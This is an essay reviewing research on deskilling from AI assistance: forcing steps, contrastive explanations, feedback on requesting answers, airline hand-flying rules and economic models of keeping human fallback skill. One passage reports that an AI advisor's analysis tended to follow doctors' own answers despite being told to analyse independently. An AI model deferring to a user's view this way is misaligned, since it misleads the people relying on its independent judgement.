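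In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested the order on a task much like the flood memo. They asked 393 people to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted, in exchange for dropping lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a chatbot only in the first third of that time, some throughout, some only in the last third, and some never. Essays earned points mainly for making valid arguments, citing documents and judging whether a source was trustworthy.

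| | AI at the start only | AI throughout | AI at the end only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the AI from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they began alone. The reversal was statistically significant, although the differences between the individual 30-minute groups were not.

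People who got the AI only at the end of 30 minutes scored no higher than those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had at first argued only against the company's offer, and they added about two arguments in its favour after consulting the AI. The testing advisor is meant to do roughly the same for the flood memo.

People who had the AI throughout remembered less of the documents than people who never had it, but this doesn't show that they would judge a new set worse. An earlier experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which Zhi and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence about learning. AI explanations of maths problems raised students' later test scores most when the students had tried the problems before seeing the explanations.

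Asking for the user's view first can make the immediate decision worse. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through difficult cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. The other doctors had scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion, so either order was much better than no AI.

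Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's analysis followed the doctor's answers, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. An advisor that has read the official's argument for a wall may likewise agree with it too readily. The designer can prevent this by having the system analyse the reports and store its conclusions before it receives her view.

### Interrupting automatic acceptance

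A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes a person think before going on. Medical examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one version, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing it and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it to appear. The comparison groups either saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

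The simulated AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. People who saw its suggestions at once accepted 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 48% for people with a forcing step.

| Correct ingredient identified | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with a forcing step also rejected some good suggestions. Forcing steps would help an organisation most where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

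The three versions did about equally well, so a simple delay may work as well as demanding an answer first. But answering first makes people practice the task, whereas people made to wait 30 seconds can either think about the meal or look out of the window. The experiment showed less automation bias, but not better retention of skill, because Buçinca and colleagues did not test people without the AI afterwards.

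An official reviewing a long AI draft needs a different kind of interruption, because the draft has no single answer to accept or reject. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI that set out a plan alongside its draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both.

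Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. Combining this with what-if questions brought no clear benefit and may have been worse. In the flood memo, a question about assumptions might lead the official to see that the comparison counts only damage in the town. But users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a supplier that relied on customer ratings could choose the less effective design.

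### Explaining the user's likely mistake

Most AI explanations list reasons for the recommendation. A contrastive explanation gives reasons why the recommendation is better than what the user would probably have chosen, so it addresses the likely gap in the user's knowledge.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. The system used one model trained on an expert's choices and another trained on the choices of ordinary people working alone. It compared the two models' predicted choices and had a language model explain how they differed. For a character who wanted both strength and flexibility, it might explain that resistance training builds more muscle but pilates does much more for flexibility.

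Everyone chose exercises for five characters alone, then for fourteen with their assigned kind of help, then for five more alone.

| Help during practice | Correct with that help | Correct afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the user's likely choice | 56% | 47% |
| User chooses first, then sees the contrast | 57% | 43% |

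People who saw the contrast with a predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and performed about as well while using the AI. The eight-point gain is less than half a question on a five-question test, and nobody checked whether it lasted. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which a design improved what people could do alone without noticeably worsening their work with the AI.

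Contrastive explanations didn't make people less likely to accept bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Choosing first didn't help either, unlike in the meals experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at someone's choice is more persuasive even when it is mistaken. This is a serious risk for the testing advisor, because a well-written argument for the wall might persuade an official who had correctly chosen storage to switch.

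The method also requires data on how people decide without AI. An agency could get this data from old case files, but once all its staff use the advisor, new files no longer show what they would have done alone. The agency would have to save its earlier records or continue collecting decisions made without the advisor.

### Hints, and help that shrinks

A hint leaves the user to finish the work. The tutor that gave Turkish students hints avoided most of the harm that the answer-giving chatbot caused. In the flood case, the advisor might hint that the river survey covers a longer stretch than the memo does. The official would still have to open the survey and work out why that matters.

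Education researchers call the choice between helping and holding back the "assistance dilemma". A learner who gets too little help stays stuck, while one who gets too much no longer does the work she was meant to learn from. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) treats this as a series of decisions about when to step in as someone reasons through a problem, and how much to reveal each time. In office work, hints take longer than answers, and they don't help when the advisor doesn't know the answer or the user needs it immediately.

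An advisor could also reduce its help as the user improves. A new official might see a full worked comparison of flood options for her first case, an outline with gaps for her fifth, and only questions about her own comparison by her twentieth. This fits the finding that guidance useful to a novice becomes redundant for someone more experienced. But there seems to be no good experiment showing that an AI advisor that reduces its help this way leaves professionals more capable than one whose help stays constant.

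Such an advisor would also need to know when the user has improved. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people scored higher while they had AI than after they lost it. The advisor would therefore have to withhold all help on some cases to find out what the user could do alone.

### An AI that criticises and doesn't write

An advisor can also leave all the writing to the user and comment on the result. The user has to choose an argument and put it into words, and the advisor points out where the argument is weak.

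People's drafts get better with AI comments. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their own writing after AI feedback, and its quality rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Whether the AI was flattering or objective made no detectable difference to the final quality. No group went without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from revising alone. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) had a stronger comparison, in a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The AI suggested comments on essays, and the assistants edited or rejected them. Students who received these comments revised their essays better than students who received comments from the assistants alone.

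The form of the comments matters too. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared comments attached to particular passages with feedback in a chat window. Attached comments led to more targeted revisions and gave writers a stronger sense that the text was theirs, but required moderately more effort. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing supportive messages about mental health, one participant felt most like an author when they wrote first and the AI improved the text, while two others felt that they were only tidying up the AI's work.

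These results concern better drafts and a sense of ownership, and don't establish that anyone later wrote better alone. Criticism has the advantage of requiring the user to make an attempt, but it saves much less time than a finished draft, so an organisation that bought the advisor to save time may not want it.

### Feedback on how much people hand over

The designs so far restrict the AI's help or change its form. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, left the help available and tried to influence how much people asked for. In August 2026 they had 704 adults in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI.

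Four of the five groups had an AI assistant during practice. It explained the method unless someone explicitly asked for a number, and it never refused an explicit request. After each problem, some people saw feedback that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and gave them something to notice about their understanding next time. The feedback did not tell them to ask for less help. Others earned points, which had no cash value, for each correct answer. They got 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

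| Group | People | Practice problems where they requested the answer | Practice score | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | None possible | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback cut the odds that someone would request an answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test question by about half (1.51). Together, the two groups with feedback scored about 5.5 percentage points higher on the test than the two AI groups without it, or a third of a question out of six. The odds ratios look more impressive than the raw scores because they estimate the change for a given person, and people differed greatly in ability and in how often they asked for answers.

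The evidence is also weaker than the word "significant" suggests. The 95% interval is 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and 0.98 to 2.33 for test questions, so both just reach 1, which would mean no effect. Maier and colleagues registered one-sided tests in advance, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, both results would narrowly miss the 5% threshold.

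Points had no significant effect on either outcome, with odds ratios of 0.66 for requests and 0.76 for test questions. People with points alone used the assistant less, but when they used it, they wanted the answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for people with feedback alone. The points may have discouraged people from asking for anything, including useful guidance.

Feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of requesting answers. About as many people requested at least one answer with feedback (38%) as with AI only (39%). But after requesting one answer, people with feedback requested the next one too 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. People who got feedback were no better at predicting their own test scores, so it may have made them feel watched more than it improved their self-knowledge.

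People who practised without AI scored 65%, about the same as the two feedback groups, so feedback did not make people better at fractions than ordinary practice would have. At best, it let them have the assistant's help and a higher practice score without falling behind.

It is also unclear that there was much harm to prevent. The AI-only group scored three points below the no-AI group, a difference well within chance. Liu and colleagues found a larger loss on fractions, with an assistant that gave answers more freely. Maier and colleagues think their assistant did less damage because people had to ask explicitly for a solution. But they also told participants to expect an unaided test, which may itself have kept them practising, whereas Liu's participants lost their chatbot without warning.

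### From fractions to flood defences

Fractions suit an experiment because every answer is right or wrong and people can improve within a session. The decision to hand over a task also looks much the same at work, where a tired official is tempted to ask for the recommendation just as a participant is tempted to ask for the answer.

However, writing a flood memo takes quite a different skill from solving fraction problems. A fraction problem gives people every number they need, while much of the work on a memo is deciding what to count. Most adults once learned fractions, so practice mainly refreshes a method they already know. Maier's participants also saw the correct solution after every problem, but nobody can show the official the correct flood defence.

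The feedback would be harder to produce. Maier's system had each problem's answer and intermediate steps, so it could distinguish guidance from a solution. With the flood memo, asking the advisor to list the main considerations could be harmless, or it could give the advisor the most important part of the job. Someone would have to decide in advance which parts of the task officials should keep practising. People who pay attention to ten feedback messages in one sitting may also start to ignore them after seeing hundreds at work.

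Evidence from professionals is a reason for caution. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. When they later answered questions without it, they showed no more knowledge than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. The experiment shows that capable adults can do good assisted work without adding to what they know, but it did not test whether feedback would change that.

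A more convincing trial would randomly give some officials the feedback for six months, then test everyone without AI on an unfamiliar case.

### Friction, workarounds and discouraged users

Users often dislike the designs that make them think. In the meals experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. In the exercise experiment, people who had to choose before seeing the AI's criticism felt less competent and less free than those who saw the contrast at once, although they learned about as much. Staff who resent an advisor may stop using it, or may meet its requirements with as little thought as possible.

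Friction doesn't have to be unpleasant. Contrasting two options from the start made people feel freer than a single recommendation did, and Maier's feedback group reported less mental effort than the group with points. The 30-minute essays suggest another compromise, in which the advisor asks for the official's view first when she has time and gives advice immediately when she doesn't. During a flood, she should see the evacuation advice at once. But if managers treat every deadline as an emergency, officials will never practise forming their own views.

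People can also get round restrictions. Some students "game the system" by clicking through a tutoring program's hints until it reveals the answer. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) notes that earlier studies have repeatedly linked this behaviour to poorer learning, though the students who do it may already have been struggling. Similarly, an official whose advisor demands her view first could type "build the wall" without thinking about it, or paste in a recommendation from another chatbot. *Verification Learning Theory* suggests a partial remedy, asking for a specific check of the evidence as well as a verdict. For example, the advisor could ask which places the damage estimate covers, and she would have to open the estimate or give it to another chatbot to find out.

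Withholding answers may hurt weaker users most. Maier and colleagues cite a classroom study by Myung and colleagues in which withholding answers discouraged less proficient students and made them more dependent on the system. Forcing steps can also favour people who already enjoy thinking hard. In the meals experiment, when the AI was wrong, these people made significantly more fully correct choices with a forcing step, while the improvement for others was too small to distinguish from chance. Maier's feedback showed no such pattern, perhaps because anyone stuck could still get the answer.

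AI companies have built some of these ideas into their products. Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all emphasise guiding questions and support for the user's own reasoning. But these are separate modes, and a person has to want to learn before choosing one. Maier and colleagues would put feedback into ordinary assistants by default, such as a remark that the assistant has solved five similar problems for the user that week. The flood official might then see a note that the advisor had chosen the preferred option in her last five memos, and an offer to let her choose first in the next one. She could still decline the offer, and probably would if the memo were due that afternoon.

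## What must the organisation do besides choosing the right tool?

An AI advisor can offer an official the chance to work out a case herself, but her employer has to give her the time to do it. Organisations have maintained rarely used skills through schedules, licensing rules and training. Airlines have the longest experience of this, but it is not entirely encouraging. The US regulator spent years urging them to let pilots fly by hand without finding out whether they did. Organisations that use AI have started to adopt similar measures, but researchers have tested very few of these measures.

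### Rules on flying by hand

The simplest rules limit how long a pilot can go without practice. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, notes that US pilots can still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years away from flying, but lose the right to fly on instruments after six months. The limits follow the 1971 experiment, in which procedural skills faded first. But airline pilots rarely stop flying, and these limits don't address flying every week with the autopilot on.

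In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent US airlines a safety alert encouraging more hand-flying in training and on ordinary flights. Auditors from the DOT Office of Inspector General later visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, to see what had come of it (*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). Two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Only two of the nine had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide data to confirm it.

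Training had similar gaps. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could to avoid making a mistake while being graded. The examiner then learns little about how well the candidate flies by hand.

The auditors asked the FAA for standards to judge whether pilots got enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to a training rule it had issued in 2013, but did not explain how it knew the rule provided enough practice. The auditors therefore left the recommendation open.

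Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with the manual-flying part of that rule, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. As of July 2026, the section *Pilots* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, requires airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a simulator every two years. These include slow flight, an arrival and departure on instruments, and flying without reliable airspeed readings, as the crew of Air France 447 had to do. The Flight Safety Foundation also reported that the rule added two hours to initial classroom training and half an hour to each refresher course, in addition to the simulator time.

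Hand-flying on ordinary flights is still voluntary. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is guidance without legal force, recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps entire flights. The captain decides when, after considering factors such as the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that familiar test exercises may not measure a pilot's real skill, and suggests adding surprises, such as an approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual displays or automatic thrust.

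### Do the rules work?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of pilots' manual skill before and after the 2019 deadline, so the argument for the rules depends on evidence that practice matters. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul fleets at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but this is much better evidence than the surveys in which pilots say practice is important.

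Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest special training for long-haul crews or moving pilots between long and short routes more often. An office could similarly rotate staff through a post where they decide cases without the advisor.

A little practice outside regular duties may not be enough to maintain a skill. Gawron describes a 1967 study of 176 military pilots by Caines and Danoff. Pilots who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties, and those who had done so for two years or more had more deficiencies than those who had done so for less time. The pilots with flying duties presumably also flew more, so the study can't separate the amount of practice from the kind. The kind of practice probably matters too. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2010 test of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000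 feet. As a group, they still fell short of the FAA's standard when they had only basic instruments. They may have been used to flying by hand with the flight director on, which is poor preparation for flying without it.

Regular work doesn't exercise every skill either. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared pilots who were flying regularly with pilots who had been away for up to two years, in three groups of eight. Twelve of the 24 had trouble programming a holding pattern (a loop that aircraft fly while they wait), and time away made no difference. Lubold and colleagues recommend continual reinforcement but did not test a programme that provided it.

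A cheaper alternative to constant practice is to let a skill lapse and retrain people when they need it. In a 1973 survey of US Army aviators that Gawron cites, the answers suggested that this would produce better-qualified pilots at lower cost. Another study put the time a commercial pilot needed to regain proficiency at 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air. Retraining could suit an agency that can wait a week for its fallback, but it requires people who once had the skill and someone who can still teach it.

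Other rules can discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the systems that monitor their flight data. A caseworker whose manager tracks her speed and error rate has the same reason to leave the advisor on. If an agency wants her to practise, it has to exclude the cases she handles without it from her targets.

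### Ten minutes of manual control

Short periods of manual work can make people better at watching a machine. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people use a flight simulator for three half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes failed to respond to a fault, and the participants were supposed to notice.

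During the first 40 minutes, everyone missed many of these failures. In the middle of the second session, the researchers had some participants do the engine task by hand for ten minutes, then returned it to the system. In another group, they did this only for people who had been monitoring poorly. Both groups then detected significantly more failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

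The manual work took only ten of the ninety minutes, about 11% of the time. People monitored better over the remaining 40 minutes, but the experiment could not show whether occasional manual work preserves a skill for years, or whether people were simply more alert after a change of task. It gives some support to the idea that a reviewer who decides a few cases from scratch each morning may read the advisor's recommendations more carefully that day.

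### The Navy goes back to the stars

In celestial navigation, a navigator measures the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, then works out the ship's position using tables or a computer. The result is accurate to a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to within metres. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s, and by 2006 the Navy had ended most of its other training in it. The Navy then began to worry that an enemy could jam GPS signals or attack the computers that use them. It resumed training ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy started teaching the subject again in 2015.

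The Navy could restore celestial navigation easily because other people still had the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since graduates needed it for their Coast Guard licences, and the Navy drew on the academy's lessons.

The new lessons at the Naval Academy reportedly took about three hours, which is very little in a four-year degree. The Navy does not seem to have published the full cost, or any test of how well crews navigate when they lose GPS without warning. If it judges success by course completion, it knows only that officers have been introduced to navigating by sextant. Three hours won't make anyone good with a sextant on a moving deck, which takes regular practice at sea.

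### Weapons designers without tests

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Until then, designers had learned their trade by predicting how a device would behave, exploding it and comparing the result with their prediction. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with designers to argue that much of their knowledge was tacit. Computer models of a weapon contained approximations, and designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if designing stopped and nobody passed this judgement on, later designers would have to reinvent some of it even if they had the documents.

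They also pointed out that the Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb and still took four years to explode a copy. The delay is suggestive, but the Soviets also had to produce the plutonium, which would have taken years however much their designers knew.

The US government responded with a programme of supercomputing, laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing warheads, which also gave younger designers problems to work on while people with testing experience were still there. The programme cost about $4.5 billion a year in its early years, but most of that went on maintaining the weapons and building equipment, and nobody can say how much was spent on keeping skills. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and the two design laboratories review each other's work. These are serious checks,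 but they are made by the same people whose judgement is in question, and the US no longer runs the nuclear tests that would settle the matter.

A clearer case is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. When the government needed more to refurbish the warheads, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the trouble with Fogbank had added $69 million to the refurbishment programme's costs and delayed it by at least a year.

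Better records might not have prevented this. According to a 2009 Los Alamos account, workers rebuilt the process from what records there were, and the material still came out wrong. The original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern suppliers' cleaner methods removed. The original makers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written that down. The workers rebuilding the process could at least tell easily whether they had succeeded, by checking the new material against the specification.

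An agency that documents how its caseworkers decide claims before automating the work will miss the steps they take without noticing. It would do better to have caseworkers keep deciding a few claims by hand, because a missing step then shows up as a wrong decision.

### Measures for AI

Proposals for AI are much the same. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists four from an article by Keren and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA (2026): settings without AI, a minimum number of cases that someone must handle unaided before getting access, access in stages, and a requirement to commit to a judgement before consulting the AI.

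Researchers have tested only the last of these to any extent, in the short experiments where people formed a view before seeing advice. The results were mixed, and most of the experiments did not test people later without the AI.

A minimum number of unaided cases is easy to administer, but nobody knows what the number should be. One trainee might need twenty simple claims and another two hundred. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychiatric Training* suggests staged access based on what a supervisor has seen the trainee do rather than time in training. The trainee would begin by criticising AI output on practice cases, and would use AI with real patients only after showing she could assess patients herself. This seems fairer than a fixed number, but it takes more of the supervisors' time, and they have to be able to judge the work. There appears to be no trial of either arrangement.

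Doctors have asked for AI-free work too. In interviews reported in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, cancer specialists wanted a plan requiring clinicians to do a certain amount of work without AI, such as outlining organs on a scan by hand. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes "AI-Off" periods in which trainee surgeons assess a case first, then see the AI's answer and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. A trainee could earn credit for giving good reasons for disagreeing with the AI.

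Some companies are setting aside time for work without AI. BCG, a management consultancy, describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, with case discussions and design exercises. It also describes an American telecommunications company that is introducing an annual three-day contest in which teams build something without AI. BCG gives no results for either. A monthly session may help morale and general problem-solving, but a loan officer who spends it discussing a case study isn't practising loan decisions.

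Shell's rule applies more directly to the work itself. According to BCG, Shell's junior staff must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis by themselves before using AI to refine it. An analyst asked why a refinery's energy bill has risen, for example, would have to decide what to compare, and might discover that the refinery had also produced more, before consulting an AI. BCG reports that in early results, juniors ask better questions, give clearer reasons for decisions and progress faster towards independent work. It gives no figures and no comparison with juniors who did not follow the rule, and it sells advice on how to adopt AI. The results are encouraging, but they don't show how well Shell's juniors work without AI.

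Most organisations have done less than this. In BCG's survey of 70 senior executives, half said they already saw people losing skills, but only one in ten worked at a company with an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to prevent it. A third said their company had never explicitly discussed the subject.

### What managers reward

People will skip practice that doesn't count towards anything. BCG reports that managers at CNIL, France's data protection authority, assess both how well employees use AI and how well they challenge its output. This gives ambitious officials a reason to maintain their skill at challenging AI. It could also encourage them to object to something in every draft, so managers need to know whether the objections are right.

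Leaders at the software company Salesforce told BCG that introducing new evaluations at the same time as new technology made staff anxious and distorted their performance. An agency might do better to start by having staff work on cases without the advisor's help as ordinary training, and use the results in promotion decisions later, once staff trust the marking. If the results never count towards promotion, the fastest way to get promoted will probably still be to approve as many of the advisor's recommendations as possible.

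Someone has to read the trainee's unaided attempt and tell her what she missed. Senior staff also need a reason to do this, because it takes time they would otherwise spend closing cases.

### The price of unaided cases

The main drawback of all this is the extra time it takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency decides 10,000 cases a year, and that each takes one hour with AI and three without. Using AI for every case takes 10,000 hours. If staff do 10% of the cases unaided, those 1,000 cases take 3,000 hours and the other 9,000 cases take 9,000 hours, for a total of 12,000. That is 20% more than using AI for every case, but 60% less than the 30,000 hours needed without AI.

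| Share of cases done unaided | Total hours if a case takes 1 hour with AI | Total hours if it takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 11,000 | 3,875 |
| 10% | 12,000 | 5,250 |
| 25% | 15,000 | 9,375 |
| All | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Doing a tenth of the cases unaided always gives up a tenth of the time that AI saves. In the first column the agency gives up 2,000 of the 20,000 hours saved, and in the second it gives up 2,750 of 27,500. But a manager who has forgotten how long the work took before AI will compare the total with the top row. By that comparison the practice looks more wasteful as the AI improves, and in the second column it more than doubles the hours.

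Having staff decide cases without the advisor also leads to more mistakes. In the earlier example, the agency got 0.4% of its decisions wrong while its reviewers were good, and staff working alone would have got 5% wrong. On 1,000 unaided cases, that means about 50 wrong decisions instead of 4, which would more than double the agency's yearly total of 40. The agency could avoid most of these mistakes by running the advisor after the officer has decided and having her look again wherever their answers differ. She would still work the case herself, and she would quickly learn where she might have gone wrong.

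Forty reviewers sharing 1,000 cases would get 25 each, about one a fortnight. No study shows whether that is enough to preserve their skill. Twenty-five is probably too few for someone learning the job, so the agency might give each of its four newcomers 125 and the other 36 reviewers about 14 each. The agency should also pick the cases at random. Staff who choose their own cases will tend to pick easy ones, and a manager under pressure may hand out only those that can't go badly wrong.

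The FAA wants captains to judge when hand-flying is safe, because a pilot can't leave a difficult approach until the next morning. A benefits officer can usually put off a difficult case, so her agency can set a firmer rule, such as a quota, with less risk. The agency would still be guessing at the right number.

The extra 2,000 hours are a little more than one full-time job. An agency that plans for them when it introduces the advisor only has to cut one post fewer. If it has already reduced its staff to match the 10,000 hours, it has to hire someone so that people have time to do work the advisor does faster, and it may no longer employ anyone who can teach them that work.

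## Who has a reason to pay for keeping human skill?

An organisation can know that its staff are losing skill and still have little financial reason to prevent it. Practice slows their work now, while much of the benefit goes to others. Staff can take their skill to another employer, the AI may not fail until a different manager is in charge, and customers or citizens bear much of the harm when it does. Economists have built several theoretical models of this choice, whose results depend on their assumptions.

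### Training that leaves with the worker

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which is useful to any employer, from training useful only to the employer that gives it. Suppose an accounting firm spends £10,000 teaching a trainee tax law, and her work is then worth £5,000 a year more. Rival firms would offer her almost £5,000 a year more. Her employer has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it doesn't recover the £10,000. As Singh and colleagues explain, Becker expected trainees in a competitive labour market to pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learned.

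Employers do pay for some general training. *Training and Innovation in Italian Manufacturing Firms* (2026) cites later work by Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who showed that firms can gain from such training when labour markets are imperfect. For example, rivals may not know how good a worker is, or wages may rise more slowly than productivity.

Firms have also trained newcomers unintentionally, because they needed the newcomers' work. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) points out that AI removes this by-product. The firm then has to pay for training separately, and Becker's argument applies in full.

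A benefits agency has more reason than an accounting firm to pay for keeping human skill, because much of what a caseworker knows, such as the agency's own rules and procedures, is worth little to other employers. This follows from Becker's distinction between general and firm-specific training.

### The fallback as an investment

Singh and colleagues' model, in *Managing the Human Fallback*, covers two periods. It concerns a worker who is less productive than the AI, so involving her lowers output now but can raise her skill later. It has four main quantities, each between 0 and 1:

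- *s*, the worker's skill, is the share of a standard workload she completes correctly without AI.
- *α*, the AI's capability, is the share it completes correctly when it works.
- *π* is the probability that the AI fails and she has to do the work alone.
- *h*, engagement, is how much of the work the firm routes through her.

When the AI fails, output is simply *s*. When it works, output is

*α − δh(α − s)*

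where *δ* measures how strongly her involvement affects the result. Her skill holds steady when *h* equals *γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*), where *φ* is the rate at which she learns and *γ* the rate at which disuse erodes her skill. As failures become rarer, this threshold rises. She then needs more engagement to keep her skill, while the firm has less use for it.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, gives rough numbers for this threshold. If AI fails in 10% of radiology cases, radiologists need to stay engaged in 92% of the work. If it fails in 30% of software tasks, developers need to stay engaged in 75%. These figures are calibrations that assume people learn only when the AI fails. An employer can provide practice without waiting for real failures by switching the AI off for some cases or planting errors in its advice.

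If workers can't move to another employer, the firm in Singh's model chooses a target level of skill and engages each worker just enough to reach it. It engages the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve. The firm has less reason to engage anyone when the AI is more reliable, but how capable the AI is makes no difference, because the firm needs workers' skill as a fallback only when the AI isn't working.

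### A simplified break-even calculation

The following version sets *δ* to 1, leaves out wages and discounting, and uses *α* = 0.9, *s* = 0.6, *π* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2. The AI works 90% of the time, and when it does, engagement lowers output by 0.2 × 0.3, so the firm loses 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 of output now.

Suppose the firm benefits in only one later period, and only if the AI fails. The expected gain is *π* times the added skill, so skill must rise by 0.054 ÷ 0.1 = 0.54 for the firm to break even. That is impossible, because it would take the worker from 0.6 to 1.14 on a scale that ends at 1. But if output during a failure is worth ten times as much as ordinary output, a rise of 0.054 is enough.

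| Chance that the AI fails | Output lost now | Rise in skill needed | Rise needed if failures matter ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 1.14 | 0.114 |
| 1% | 0.059 | 5.94 | 0.594 |

With an AI that fails 1% of the time, even the tenfold weight isn't enough, since this worker's skill can rise by only 0.4.

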